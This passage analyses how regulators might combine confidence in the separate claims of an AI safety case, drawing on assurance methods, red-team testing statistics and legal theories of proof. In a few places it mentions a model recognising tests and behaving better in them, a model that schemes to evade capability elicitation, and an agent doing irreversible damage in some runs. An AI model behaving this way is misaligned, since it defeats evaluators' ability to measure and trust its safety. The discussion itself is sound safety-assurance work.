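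Doubt about independence can also cancel the benefit of a second argument. Bloomfield and Rushby combine software testing, which gives 95% confidence, with a separate analysis of the code, which gives 90%. If the two arguments are independent, they give 99.5% together, but Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this to 89.5% when the assessor is only 90% confident that the arguments are adequately diverse and independent. That reduction seems too large, since the testing alone justified 95%, but the assessor can't keep the full 99.5% either.

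A safety case may need all its main claims to be true but support one of them with several layers, any of which would be enough. Claim A, that the public safeguards hold, might rest on the model's training to refuse, a filter on requests and a monitor on answers. With the probabilities in the table, confidence in A would be about 0.999 if the layers were independent and 0.978 if they depended on the same testing method. A reviewer who assumes independence throughout may therefore underestimate the probability that A, B and C are all true and overestimate the probability that A is true.

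### What claims about an AI model have in common

When one team evaluates every safeguard, an attack that nobody on the team has thought of will be missing from all the tests. Outside testers help only if they look for different things or in different ways. A second team that uses the first team's test suite would probably miss the same attack.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. If the elicitation is weak, every test that relies on it will understate the model's capabilities. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of possible defeaters includes the discovery that comparable methods have failed to bring out a capability. Such a discovery should make a developer reassess its confidence in its own method.

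A developer may have another AI model grade the answers. If the grader tends to mistake harmful answers for harmless ones, it will bias every test it grades towards a safer result, and running more tests won't average the error out. The model being evaluated can also be a shared cause of error if it recognises tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary use.

All of these make evidence misleading, but other shared causes can make several claims false at once. Barrett and colleagues observe that the same budget and staff may support monitoring for attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. A cut to that budget could weaken all three. In the three-route example, an employee working for an attacker might both disable the safeguards and copy the weights.

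### Why reviewers rarely know how strong the dependence is

To measure the dependence directly, an assessor would need to know which claims were false in each of many comparable deployments. Companies release too few models for anyone to distinguish a joint failure rate of 22 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000. They may also never learn that a claim was false, since a careful thief could copy the weights without leaving a trace.

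Dung and Mai try to judge the dependence by considering which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques for training or designing safe AI fail. They conclude that three techniques that are easy to apply today (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements) share almost all of these conditions. They call the analysis highly exploratory. It also doesn't give a reviewer a number to use, because two techniques that might fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail together.

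For claims that aren't independent, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. They make the assumptions visible, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. Ten true-or-false claims have 1,024 possible combinations, so a full description of their dependence takes 1,023 probabilities. If a single true-or-false cause explains all the dependence, 21 are enough, but the assessor then has to defend that assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning such values a "huge difficulty" even in their simple examples with two lines of argument.

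Older fields also have this problem. According to Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, engineers assessing earthquake safety have long simplified by treating component failures as fully independent or fully dependent, or by basing their estimates on the weakest component.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors who don't know whether claims are correlated should run "what if" exercises, and investigate further if the answer makes a significant difference. For example, if a reviewer lowers the probability that the shared testing method is sound from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability that all three necessary claims are true falls from 0.778 to about 0.619. To reach the threshold of 0.75, the reviewer needs to be about 86.5% confident that the method is sound. The reviewer can then investigate whether that much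 confidence is justified, perhaps by asking a separate team to repeat some of the tests with its own elicitation method and a different grader.

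## Setting a threshold for each claim

A reviewer who can't estimate how strongly the claims depend on one another can still follow a rule that uses only the confidence in each claim. The regulator might set the same minimum confidence for every claim, divide a total allowance for doubt among the claims, limit the sum of the doubts, or judge the case by its weakest claim. The table applies these rules to the three-route example, with a required confidence of 0.75.

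| Rule | What the reviewer compares | Decision | Lowest joint confidence a three-claim case could have and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | Each claim with 0.75 | Approve | 0.25 |
| Divided allowance, equal shares | Each doubt with 0.083 | Refuse | 0.75 |
| Sum of doubts | 0.45 with 0.25 | Refuse | 0.75 |
| Weakest claim | 0.80 with 0.75 | Approve | 0.25 |

### One minimum for every claim

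Under a common threshold, the regulator chooses a minimum confidence, the reviewer compares every claim with it, and the case passes if every claim meets it. At 0.75, claims A, B and C all pass. At 0.85, A only just passes and C fails. At 0.90, only B passes.

The rule is easy to apply, but it puts hardly any limit on the probability that some claim is false. Three independent claims at 0.75 have a probability of about 0.42 of all being true, and if the claims are dependent, that probability can be as low as 0.25. Four claims at 0.75 might never all be true. Each has a 0.25 probability of being false, so if no two are ever false together, exactly one is always false. Raising the minimum to 0.95 only increases the number of claims needed for this to happen to twenty.

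### Dividing an allowance for doubt

A regulator who wants a confidence of 0.75 in the whole case can tolerate a total doubt of 0.25. Before seeing the evidence, the regulator divides this doubt among the claims. The reviewer then checks that the doubt about each claim stays within its share. With equal shares of about 0.083, each claim needs a confidence of about 0.917, and A, B and C all fail.

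The shares don't have to be equal. The regulator might give C 0.15 and the others 0.05 each, because it is harder to be sure how customers will behave. The three-route example would fail under any division, because its doubts add up to 0.45. If every claim stays within its share, confidence in the whole case is at least 0.75, no matter how the claims depend on one another.

Statisticians use the same idea, called the Bonferroni correction, when they run several tests and want to limit the chance of any false result. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version for evaluating a model for several dangerous capabilities at once.

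The best-known allowance of this kind comes from aircraft certification. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says the target for large aeroplanes was at most one catastrophic system failure in ten million flight hours. Engineers could tell whether an aeroplane met the target only after analysing all its systems together, so the people who set the standard arbitrarily assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and allowed each of them one failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same arithmetic and reports that the European Union's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to some electric aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas.

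The division lets each system's engineers work to their own target without waiting for everyone else's results. An AI developer's security team and its customer-vetting team could do the same. But the total is reliable only if the assumed number of conditions is accurate. If an aeroplane had 300 conditions, each exactly at its limit, the overall rate would be three in ten million.

Aircraft engineers divide a failure rate, whereas the regulator in the three-route example divides doubt about whether claims are true. Doubt is harder to keep small. If a safety case made a separate claim about each of 100 failure conditions, and the regulator allowed a total doubt of 0.05 split evenly among them, the reviewer would need to be 99.95% confident in each claim. An engineer who calculates a failure rate of one in a billion may be much less than 99.95% sure that the calculation is right.

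Aviation regulators don't rely on the numbers alone. American rules also contain a requirement about single failures, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, on complying with those rules, offers its methods as a supplement to engineering judgement. For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA thinks evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability, so it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator could treat claim C similarly, by requiring a set vetting procedure when nobody can defend a figure for how customers will behave.

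### Adding up the doubts

Fixed shares can waste part of the allowance. Suppose the developer in the three-route example raised A to 0.92, B to 0.95 and C to 0.88. The doubts would be 0.08, 0.05 and 0.12, which add up to exactly the 0.25 allowed. The case would still fail under equal shares, because the doubt about C exceeds its share of 0.083 while B leaves part of its share unused.

If the reviewer compares only the total with 0.25, this improved case passes. This is technically a threshold for the whole case, but the reviewer can apply it without knowing how the claims depend on each other. It offers the same protection as the divided allowance and rejects fewer cases.

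The rule still rejects some cases that meet the regulator's target, because it counts doubts in full even when they have the same source. In the previous section, the three claims that rested on one testing method each had a doubt of 0.105. These doubts add up to 0.315, so the reviewer would reject the case, although the probability that all three claims were true was 0.778.

### Taking the weakest claim as the verdict

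The weakest claim in the three-route example is C, at 0.80, so the reviewer reports 0.80 for the whole case. This is the same calculation as Clermont's minimum rule. If the lowest figure is at least 0.75, all the others are too, so comparing it with 0.75 always leads to the same decision as applying a common threshold of 0.75 to every claim.

The report is more misleading, however, because a reader who sees 0.80 beside the top-level claim will probably take it as the chance that no route is open. It is only the highest value that chance could have, so a figure below 0.75 is a sound reason to refuse a case.

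### What Assurance 2.0 requires of each claim

Barrett and colleagues applied some of this arithmetic to an AI safety case from a published template about cyber misuse. The case's main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two other claims, that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous even without safeguards and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues assess the case with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which separates the logic of a case from the confidence in its parts.

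The developer first builds an argument in which every step from sub-claims to a higher claim is deductively valid. Barrett and colleagues recommend using only two rules of inference. One joins separate claims into a conjunction, and the other derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. The seven-day shutdown argument met this standard only after they added the side-claim about delays.

The lowest-level claims in the argument rest on evidence, which can't prove them with certainty. Experts judge whether the evidence for each claim is weighty enough, and if they think so, the developer proceeds as though the claim were true. This sets a threshold for each claim and involves the same rounding up that Schwartz and Sober object to in Nesson's account of juries.

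The weight of evidence is also different from the reviewer's confidence after seeing it. One measure of weight is the probability of the claim given the evidence minus its probability beforehand. Suppose a reviewer was already 0.84 confident in claim A and a test raised this to 0.85. The claim would pass a threshold of 0.75, but the test would have added only 0.01. If the reviewer had started at 0.50, the test would have added 0.35. A regulator who sets only a minimum confidence can't tell these situations apart, and might approve a model largely on what the reviewer believed before reading the case. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how much weight is enough.

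Next, the developer's own staff and then outsiders search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which opposing lawyers are both biased but partly offset each other's bias. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, however strong the rest of the case is. If the defeater turns out to be true, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Minor doubts can remain if someone assesses the risk they pose and accepts it.

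The assessors calculate a probability for the case only after this, and they include the doubts they set aside when they treated the evidence as sufficient.

### The numbers Barrett and colleagues obtained

Barrett and colleagues assumed the figures in the table for illustration and used them to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim. Each side-claim states a condition for the evidence to count, for example that a test of the emergency protocol resembled real conditions.

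| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They also gave 0.8 to the side-claim about delays. Multiplying all the figures gives about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero. The evidence figures alone multiply to 0.43, so a reviewer who ignored the side-claims would have thought the seven-day claim more than twice as likely.

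To reach 0.95 for this small fragment, each of the seven figures would have to be about 0.993. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about how people will behave in a future emergency, and a complete safety case would be much larger.

Barrett and colleagues also tested a version of the Delphi method for obtaining figures, although they didn't use it for the ones in the table. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The researchers had no human experts available, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to reach approximate agreement. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, its probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus,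 meaning they more closely matched how often events happened.

The panel then rated eight possible defeaters and gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that the model schemes and evades attempts to draw out its abilities through further training. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times, the results for each defeater varied by only a few percentage points.

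They reasonably treat this consistency as an advantage, because another assessor could reproduce the figures, but it isn't evidence that the figures are right. Fifty copies of one model share its training and its blind spots, whatever roles they play. A forecaster who is well calibrated on general questions can also judge a particular developer poorly, since giving cautious answers to everything can produce good calibration. The seven similar ratings for quite different defeaters may be a sign of such caution.

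Barrett and colleagues are frank about other weaknesses:

- The calculation assumes that the claims are independent and equally important.
- Each extra claim with any doubt lowers the result, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one.
- Assessors may adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but the adjustments are subjective.
- Even an overall confidence of 0.95 may be too low for the most serious harms.

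They found the numbers more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In their example, disproving the doubt about monitoring would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while disproving the doubt about the emergency protocol would raise it only to 0.20. The comparison could help a developer choose which problem to work on even if neither confidence figure is reliable.

### Whether anyone should trust such numbers

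Safety engineers' main criticism of methods like these is that nobody has checked whether they work. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) said they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when practitioners used it. Supporters of the techniques usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than running controlled experiments or studying past cases. Graydon and Holloway also found examples in which some techniques gave implausible answers. In later work they concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

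Bloomfield and Rushby replied that their method was different because assessors use it only on arguments they have already found to be sound, and its calculations are conservative. Both points have some merit. Checking the logic first keeps assessors from overlooking an invalid step because of a high number, and a method that errs on the low side is unlikely to produce a false approval through the calculation itself. But the calculation is conservative only about how doubts combine. If an assessor gives 0.95 to a claim that deserves 0.60, adding up the doubts does not correct the error.

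In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for the top-level claim and take almost no account of how the argument works. For example, if a developer offers two sub-claims because they approach the same concern in different ways, the second should raise confidence. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several sub-claims, and they argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it.

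Their change of mind doesn't make the old arithmetic wrong for claims like A, B and C. When all the claims must be true, a low result may be correct. A method can avoid the known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. To show that a method is accurate, someone would have to check how often claims rated at, say, 0.90 turned out to be true, which is the kind of study Graydon and Holloway found missing.

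Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that using numbers can be harmful. They cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates beforehand while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. They also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, assessors use the calculated doubt to keep track of weak parts of an argument, not to make overall decisions. A regulator who used it as a pass mark would be going against its designers' advice.

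### What testing can establish about one claim

For some claims, a reviewer can replace part of this judgement with test results. If attempts to defeat a model's safeguards are independent and each has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this falls just below 5% at 299 attempts. So if 299 attempts all fail, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%.

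Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly the requirement grows as the harm becomes rarer. The table's last column gives the chance that a model whose true rate was at the limit would show no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set.

| Claim about the rate of harmful outputs | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing |
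|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur examined eight test suites, seven of which have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, so none could support a claim of "below 0.1%" at this standard. Kaur still sees value in such tests, because a clean result is good evidence against harms that would be common if the model were unsafe. But even a test with 100,000 prompts would have about a 37% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Similarly, aircraft makers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion hours by testing alone.

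The 95% in these calculations means that a model with a success rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the reviewer's confidence in the claim, which should also depend on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer thinks the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability. After 299 clean trials, the probability of the lower rate is only about 0.82, because a model with a rate of 0.5% would also have failed the test quite often. Requiring 95% confidence from a test is therefore different from requiring a reviewer's confidence of 0.95, and the regulator should specify which rule applies.

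A low success rate per attempt also does not establish claim A. If attackers succeed in 0.1% of independent attempts, a thousand attempts give them about a 63% chance of at least one success. To conclude from a test result that the safeguards hold, the developer also needs an argument about how many attempts outsiders can make before someone stops them.

Testing several claims requires more trials for each one. If a regulator allows a total error rate of 5% for three tests and divides it equally, each test needs 408 clean trials to support "below 1%", compared with 299 for a single test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential procedure that lets testers review results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were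 too small to support the policy claims attached to them.

### When the trials aren't what they seem

These figures assume independent trials, but test designers often write many prompts from one template. In Kaur's example, each family has 25 prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, 520 such prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each adapted to the last, has carried out one trial in Kaur's sense and would have to start from scratch for a second.

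A few good trials can still be stronger evidence than thousands of poor ones. In another of Kaur's invented examples, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate these success rates, developers have to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and ideally on an acceptable one too. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such dangerous models but almost never publish the resulting success rates.

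An auditor can miss even a common harm by watching too few runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 32 runs in which a frontier AI agent attempted the same task. The agent did irreversible damage in five and completed the task properly in the other 27, so an auditor who watched one run would have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 5 in 32 is the true rate, 18 independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The task was the only one of 20 on which this model did damage, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly too high to call the harm rare.

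*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a complete procedure for setting a threshold and testing a system against it. A public authority decides what probability of failure is acceptable and for which inputs. Testers then make small random changes to inputs, record how close the system comes to a wrong answer, and fit a normal distribution to the results. They estimate the probability of failure from the tail of that distribution, so they don't need to observe a failure.

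This usefully separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical one. But how many trials it saves depends on the shape of the curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution doesn't always hold. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so their certificate would not help with A, B or C. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a low average failure rate offers little protection if they can find the inputs that work.

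Red-team tests have a further limitation when the claim is about serious help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that testers usually stop once a model produces harmful content, and rarely compare it with what a motivated person could achieve using ordinary tools such as a web search. Testers would therefore count a harmful answer as a failure of the safeguards even if it adds little to an attacker's abilities, and such an answer would not necessarily make claim A false.

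Claims B and C are harder to test than A. A developer can hire people to try to steal the weights, but no one can run 299 independent copies of a year in which real thieves might try. Using a common threshold of 0.75 would therefore mean treating the figures for B and C, which came mostly from judgement, as if they were as reliable as the figure for A, which came partly from trials.

### Grounds for refusal and grounds for approval

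Per-claim thresholds are most useful when a reviewer refuses a case. If the regulator requires 0.85 for each claim and the reviewer gives claim C a probability of 0.80, the developer learns which claim failed and by how much. It can then dispute the evidence about its customers, improve the vetting or withdraw the less restricted access. A refusal because the whole case has a probability of 0.612 is harder to answer, since that figure combines three judgements with an assumption about how the claims depend on each other.

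Setting a minimum for each claim also guards against the mistake of averaging, which most of Irvine's participants made. The seven figures that Barrett and colleagues assumed average about 0.79, which looks respectable, but the 0.6 for the evidence about monitoring and the 0.7 for whether the emergency test was realistic would both fall below a minimum of 0.75.

That every claim meets a minimum confidence level is a poor reason to approve a safety case. Confidence that all the claims are true together can still be too low, and developers can get a weak claim through by splitting it into smaller claims that each pass. Reviewers can limit the total doubt by dividing the allowed amount among the claims, or by adding up the doubts about each claim and comparing the sum with the limit. Both methods reject some cases that are within the limit, because they count overlapping doubts more than once.

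A regulator can combine the rules. To reach 0.75 overall, it could refuse any case with a claim below 0.75, approve any case whose doubts add up to no more than 0.25, and require evidence about dependence for the rest. In the three-route example, A, B and C would all pass the minimum, but their doubts together exceed the 0.25 limit by 0.20. The developer would have to reduce those doubts or show that the same underlying problems account for enough of the doubt about all three routes.

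## Comparing rival explanations of the evidence

A reviewer who distrusts fixed numbers can judge a safety case by comparing explanations. The developer explains the evidence by claiming that no route is open. The reviewer looks for rival explanations in which some route is open, and asks whether any of them accounts for the evidence at least as well. The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think courts decide cases in roughly this way, and call their view relative plausibility theory. They developed it for trials, so applying it to safety cases extends it.

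### Finding explanations and choosing between them

*Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (Pardo and Allen, 2008) starts from what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, in which people think of possible explanations for the evidence and then choose the best one. For example, when investigators find a defendant's DNA at a crime scene, they infer that the defendant was once there, because that would explain the DNA. They could be wrong, since someone might have planted it. In court, the law limits the relevant explanations to those that bear on liability, but the people involved can consider any of these they can think of.

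To choose between explanations, Pardo and Allen borrow several criteria from philosophers. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it:

- is consistent;
- covers more facts, and more kinds of fact;
- fits what people already believe about the world;
- is simple;
- needs few assumptions whose only purpose is to rescue it.

They offer no formula for combining these criteria, and think people have to weigh them against one another in each case.

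Suppose that during a six-month pilot, nobody reports misuse by any of the customers in claim C, but one customer's account is unusually busy for a single night. The developer says the customer was running a scheduled security test. A rival explanation is that a thief took over the account. Both explain the busy night, but the rival explanation also requires assuming that the developer's monitoring missed the theft. If the customer's records show a test scheduled for that night, anyone who prefers the rival explanation must dismiss them as a coincidence or a forgery. The reviewer can see that the developer's explanation is better without assigning a probability to either.

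How good an explanation is also depends on its rivals. Pardo and Allen imagine a missing necklace that turns up in a maid's pocket. "The maid stole it" is a good explanation if everyone agrees that somebody stole the necklace, but a poor one if the dispute is whether she stole it or received it as a gift, because the necklace would be in her pocket either way. Similarly, good vetting explains why the pilot produced no reports of misuse instead of many, but it explains much less if the dispute is whether misuse was absent or went unnoticed.

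Pardo and Allen argue that people judge how likely an explanation is partly by how well it would explain the evidence. They think probability theories of proof depend on these judgements without accounting for them. Their argument goes further than saying that people should choose the likeliest explanation, which hardly anyone would dispute.

### Higher standards of proof

Under the ordinary civil standard, the claimant's explanation has to be more plausible than the defendant's. Stricter standards require it to be more plausible by a wider margin. *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?* (Dahlman, 2024) quotes a different test, which Allen proposed for criminal trials in 1991. A juror who finds a plausible scenario consistent with innocence should vote to acquit. Under this test, the prosecution loses if any plausible story of innocence remains, even if its own story is more plausible.

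A regulator might like the criminal test because it puts a heavy burden on the developer. But Dahlman finds twelve meanings of "plausible" in writing about legal evidence, and Allen and Pardo don't say which one they mean. Allen has replied that the word can remain an "undefined primitive". The table applies four of Dahlman's meanings to the rival explanation that A and B are true but C is false, from the three-route example. If the claims are independent, this rival has a probability of 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.153.

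| "Plausible" means | Dahlman's definition | Is the rival plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Probability above zero | Yes |
| Eligible | Clearly above zero but below 0.5 | Yes |
| Probable | Above 0.5 but well below 1 | No |
| Front-runner | No other explanation considered is as probable | No |

Suppose a regulator approves a model only when no plausible rival explanation remains. The regulator would refuse this model if "plausible" means possible or eligible, and approve it if the word means probable or front-runner. If it means possible, hardly any model could pass. Dahlman worries that an ambiguous standard leads courts to treat like cases differently, and this applies equally to two reviewers in the same agency.

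Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, tries to make the comparison precise. He thinks the two camps have confused a task with a method of performing it. "Sorting numbers" describes a task, and a particular sorting program is one way to do it. In the same way, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory supplies a method. He relies on a theorem by Richard Cox, according to which anyone whose judgements of plausibility meet certain consistency requirements must in effect be using probabilities. Relative plausibility then becomes the ratio of two probabilities after seeing the evidence, called the posterior odds:

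posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Lazic also translates the criteria into numbers. Suppose the prosecution says that one person committed a murder, while the defence blames six unconnected people. Even if both explanations fit the evidence equally well, a juror can divide the support for the defence's explanation by a penalty for complexity. Lazic suggests that the penalty might be at least 15, the number of pairs among six people. Allen and Pardo distrust such figures, and Lazic quotes their complaint that the numbers are "literally just made up by the decision maker". But a reviewer who agrees with them can still use odds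 to find out what a rule of comparison would approve.

### Which rivals the reviewer counts

Three claims that can each be true or false give eight combinations. In one, every route is closed, and the other seven are rival explanations. If the claims are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.612 |
| Only C false | 0.153 |
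| Only A false | 0.108 |
| Only B false | 0.068 |
| A and C false | 0.027 |
| B and C false | 0.017 |
| A and B false | 0.012 |
| All three claims false | 0.003 |

Suppose a regulator approves a case if "all true" is at least three times as probable as its rival. The decision then depends on what the reviewer counts as the rival.

| Rival | Its probability | Odds in favour of "all true" | Decision |
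|---|---|---|---|
| The best single rival (only C false) | 0.153 | 4 to 1 | Approve |
| All seven rivals together | 0.388 | 1.6 to 1 | Refuse |
| All three claims false | 0.003 | 204 to 1 | Approve |

The evidence and the reviewer's confidence in each claim are the same in every row, but the odds in the last row are about 129 times the odds in the middle row.

The comparison with all the rivals together is a whole-case threshold in another form. Let *p* be the probability that all the necessary claims are true. On every rival at least one of them is false, so the rivals together have a probability of 1 − *p*. If the regulator requires "all true" to be at least *r* times as probable as the rivals together, the case passes when

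*p* ≥ *r*(1 − *p*).

Adding *rp* to both sides gives *p*(1 + *r*) ≥ *r*, and dividing by 1 + *r* gives

*p* ≥ *r*/(1 + *r*).

A threshold of 0.50 therefore corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, 0.75 to odds of 3 to 1, and 0.95 to odds of 19 to 1. Each step also works in reverse, so both rules approve the same cases. The proof doesn't assume that the claims are independent.

The comparison with the best single rival is also a threshold in disguise, but for each claim. "All true" and "only C false" agree about A and B, so for independent claims those probabilities cancel:

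(0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80) / (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.80/0.20 = 4.

This leaves only the odds on C. If every claim is more likely true than false, the most probable single rival is the one in which only the weakest claim is false. "All true" therefore beats every single rival by at least 3 to 1 exactly when each claim has a probability of at least 0.75. A regulator who adopted this comparison to avoid the weaknesses of a common threshold would still be applying one. The comparison would also approve, by 4 to 1, the case with ten independent claims at 0.80 that passed under Clermont's minimum rule, although those claims are probably not all true.

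### Nesson, Cheng and Lazic

Nesson argued that judging the elements separately leads courts to the most probable story. In the example that Schwartz and Sober quote, element A has a probability of 0.70 and element B has 0.60. The story in which both are true has a probability of 0.42. That is less than half, but more than any of the other three combinations, which have probabilities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. Schwartz and Sober reply that the plaintiff loses if either element is false, so the defendant can add these three probabilities instead of choosing one, and win with 0.58.

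Schwartz and Sober also show that a plaintiff who proves each element may not have the most probable story. They imagine two independent elements, A and B, each with a probability of 0.60, and a defendant who contests only A. The defendant's story has a probability of 0.40, because it requires only that A be false, whether or not B is true. The plaintiff's story requires both A and B to be true, so its probability is only 0.36.

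The level of detail matters in the three-route example too. The rival in which only C is false has a probability of 0.153. If the rival is simply that C is false, whether or not A and B are true, its probability is 0.20 and the developer's lead shrinks from 4:1 to about 3.1:1. A developer could make each rival look weaker by describing it in more detail, just as it could benefit from splitting a claim under a common threshold. If the reviewer adds up the probabilities of all the rivals, dividing them differently doesn't change the total.

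Edward Cheng, another legal scholar, proposed that a plaintiff should win if her case is more probable than the defendant's. If the defendant has several possible stories, the court compares her case with each one separately. In the three-route example, the developer would win all seven comparisons, the closest by 4 to 1. Schwartz and Sober think this proposal has the same fault as other attempts to let a plaintiff win with a probability below 0.5. Supporters of relative plausibility have also rejected it.

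Cheng's method makes some sense when a defendant has committed to one story and the court has to choose between two people. A reviewer of a safety case has no reason to consider the rivals one at a time, because a regulator would be wrong to approve the model if any route is open.

Lazic gets a far larger lead for the plaintiff, with a claim that has two elements at 0.70 each. Their joint probability is 0.49 if they are independent, which falls just short of 0.5. He converts each probability into odds and multiplies them:

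(0.70/0.30) × (0.70/0.30) ≈ 5.4.

He concludes that the evidence favours the plaintiff by 5.4 to 1 and that the conjunction problem disappears. But his calculation compares only the probability that both elements are true (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) with the probability that both are false (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). It leaves out the two combinations in which exactly one element is false. These have a combined probability of 0.42, and the plaintiff should lose in both. Including them makes the odds 0.49 to 0.51, slightly against her.

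Lazic specifies that the rival should be the explanation the defence actually gives, not everything that contradicts the plaintiff's. His figure is right if the defendant's only explanation is that both elements are false. But if the defendant admits one element and disputes the other, that explanation has a probability of 0.21, and the plaintiff's is only 2.3 times as probable. The result therefore depends on which defence the defendant chooses, and the example doesn't mention that choice.

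In a safety case, this method would reward a developer for adding doubtful claims. Any claim with a probability above 0.5 has odds above 1, so including it increases the product. If the developer in the three-route example added a fourth necessary claim with a probability of 0.60, the odds would rise from 204:1 to 306:1, while the probability that all the claims are true would fall from 0.612 to about 0.367. Ten claims with a probability of 0.80 each would have combined odds of more than a million to one.

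Lazic also questions why anyone should calculate the joint probability, since the law requires only that each element meet the standard. He regards the choice of standard as a policy question that probability theory can't settle. That is a reasonable defence of a court that follows such a rule, but a reviewer who wants to know whether any route is open needs the joint probability regardless of the legal rule.

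### Whether the winning story must contain each element

Pardo and Allen have another reason for thinking that comparison avoids the conjunction problem. They say, in a passage that Schwartz and Sober quote, that jurors first choose the best explanation of the evidence as a whole, then check whether it includes every element of the claim. Since jurors don't judge the elements one by one, they have no separate probabilities to multiply.

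Schwartz and Sober ask what it means for an explanation to include an element. If the plaintiff needs the better explanation on each element, jurors must judge the elements one by one, and she must also win on the whole claim. If each element instead needs a probability above 0.5, Pardo and Allen are applying to the elements a threshold they consider too abstract for the whole claim. In both versions, a plaintiff can meet the standard for every element but not for the whole claim. Nance removes this conflict by treating the elements as necessary but not sufficient, but his solution works just as well with an ordinary threshold of 0.5.

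This objection seems partly unfair, because jurors can sometimes check for an element by logic alone. In Pardo and Allen's example, a judge tells jurors that a driver was negligent if he drove through a red light. Once they accept that he did, they can deduce that he was negligent without judging another probability. A reviewer could likewise accept or reject the developer's whole account and then check that it includes A, B and C. But the reviewer still has to decide how probable the whole account must be.

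Pardo and Allen don't require the plaintiff's explanation to be more probable than not. In their typical trial, the plaintiff's explanation has a probability of 0.4 and each of two defences has 0.1. They let the defendant combine the defences, which avoids the mistake Schwartz and Sober find in Nesson, but the plaintiff still wins by 0.4 to 0.2. The remaining 0.4 belongs to explanations that neither side has presented.

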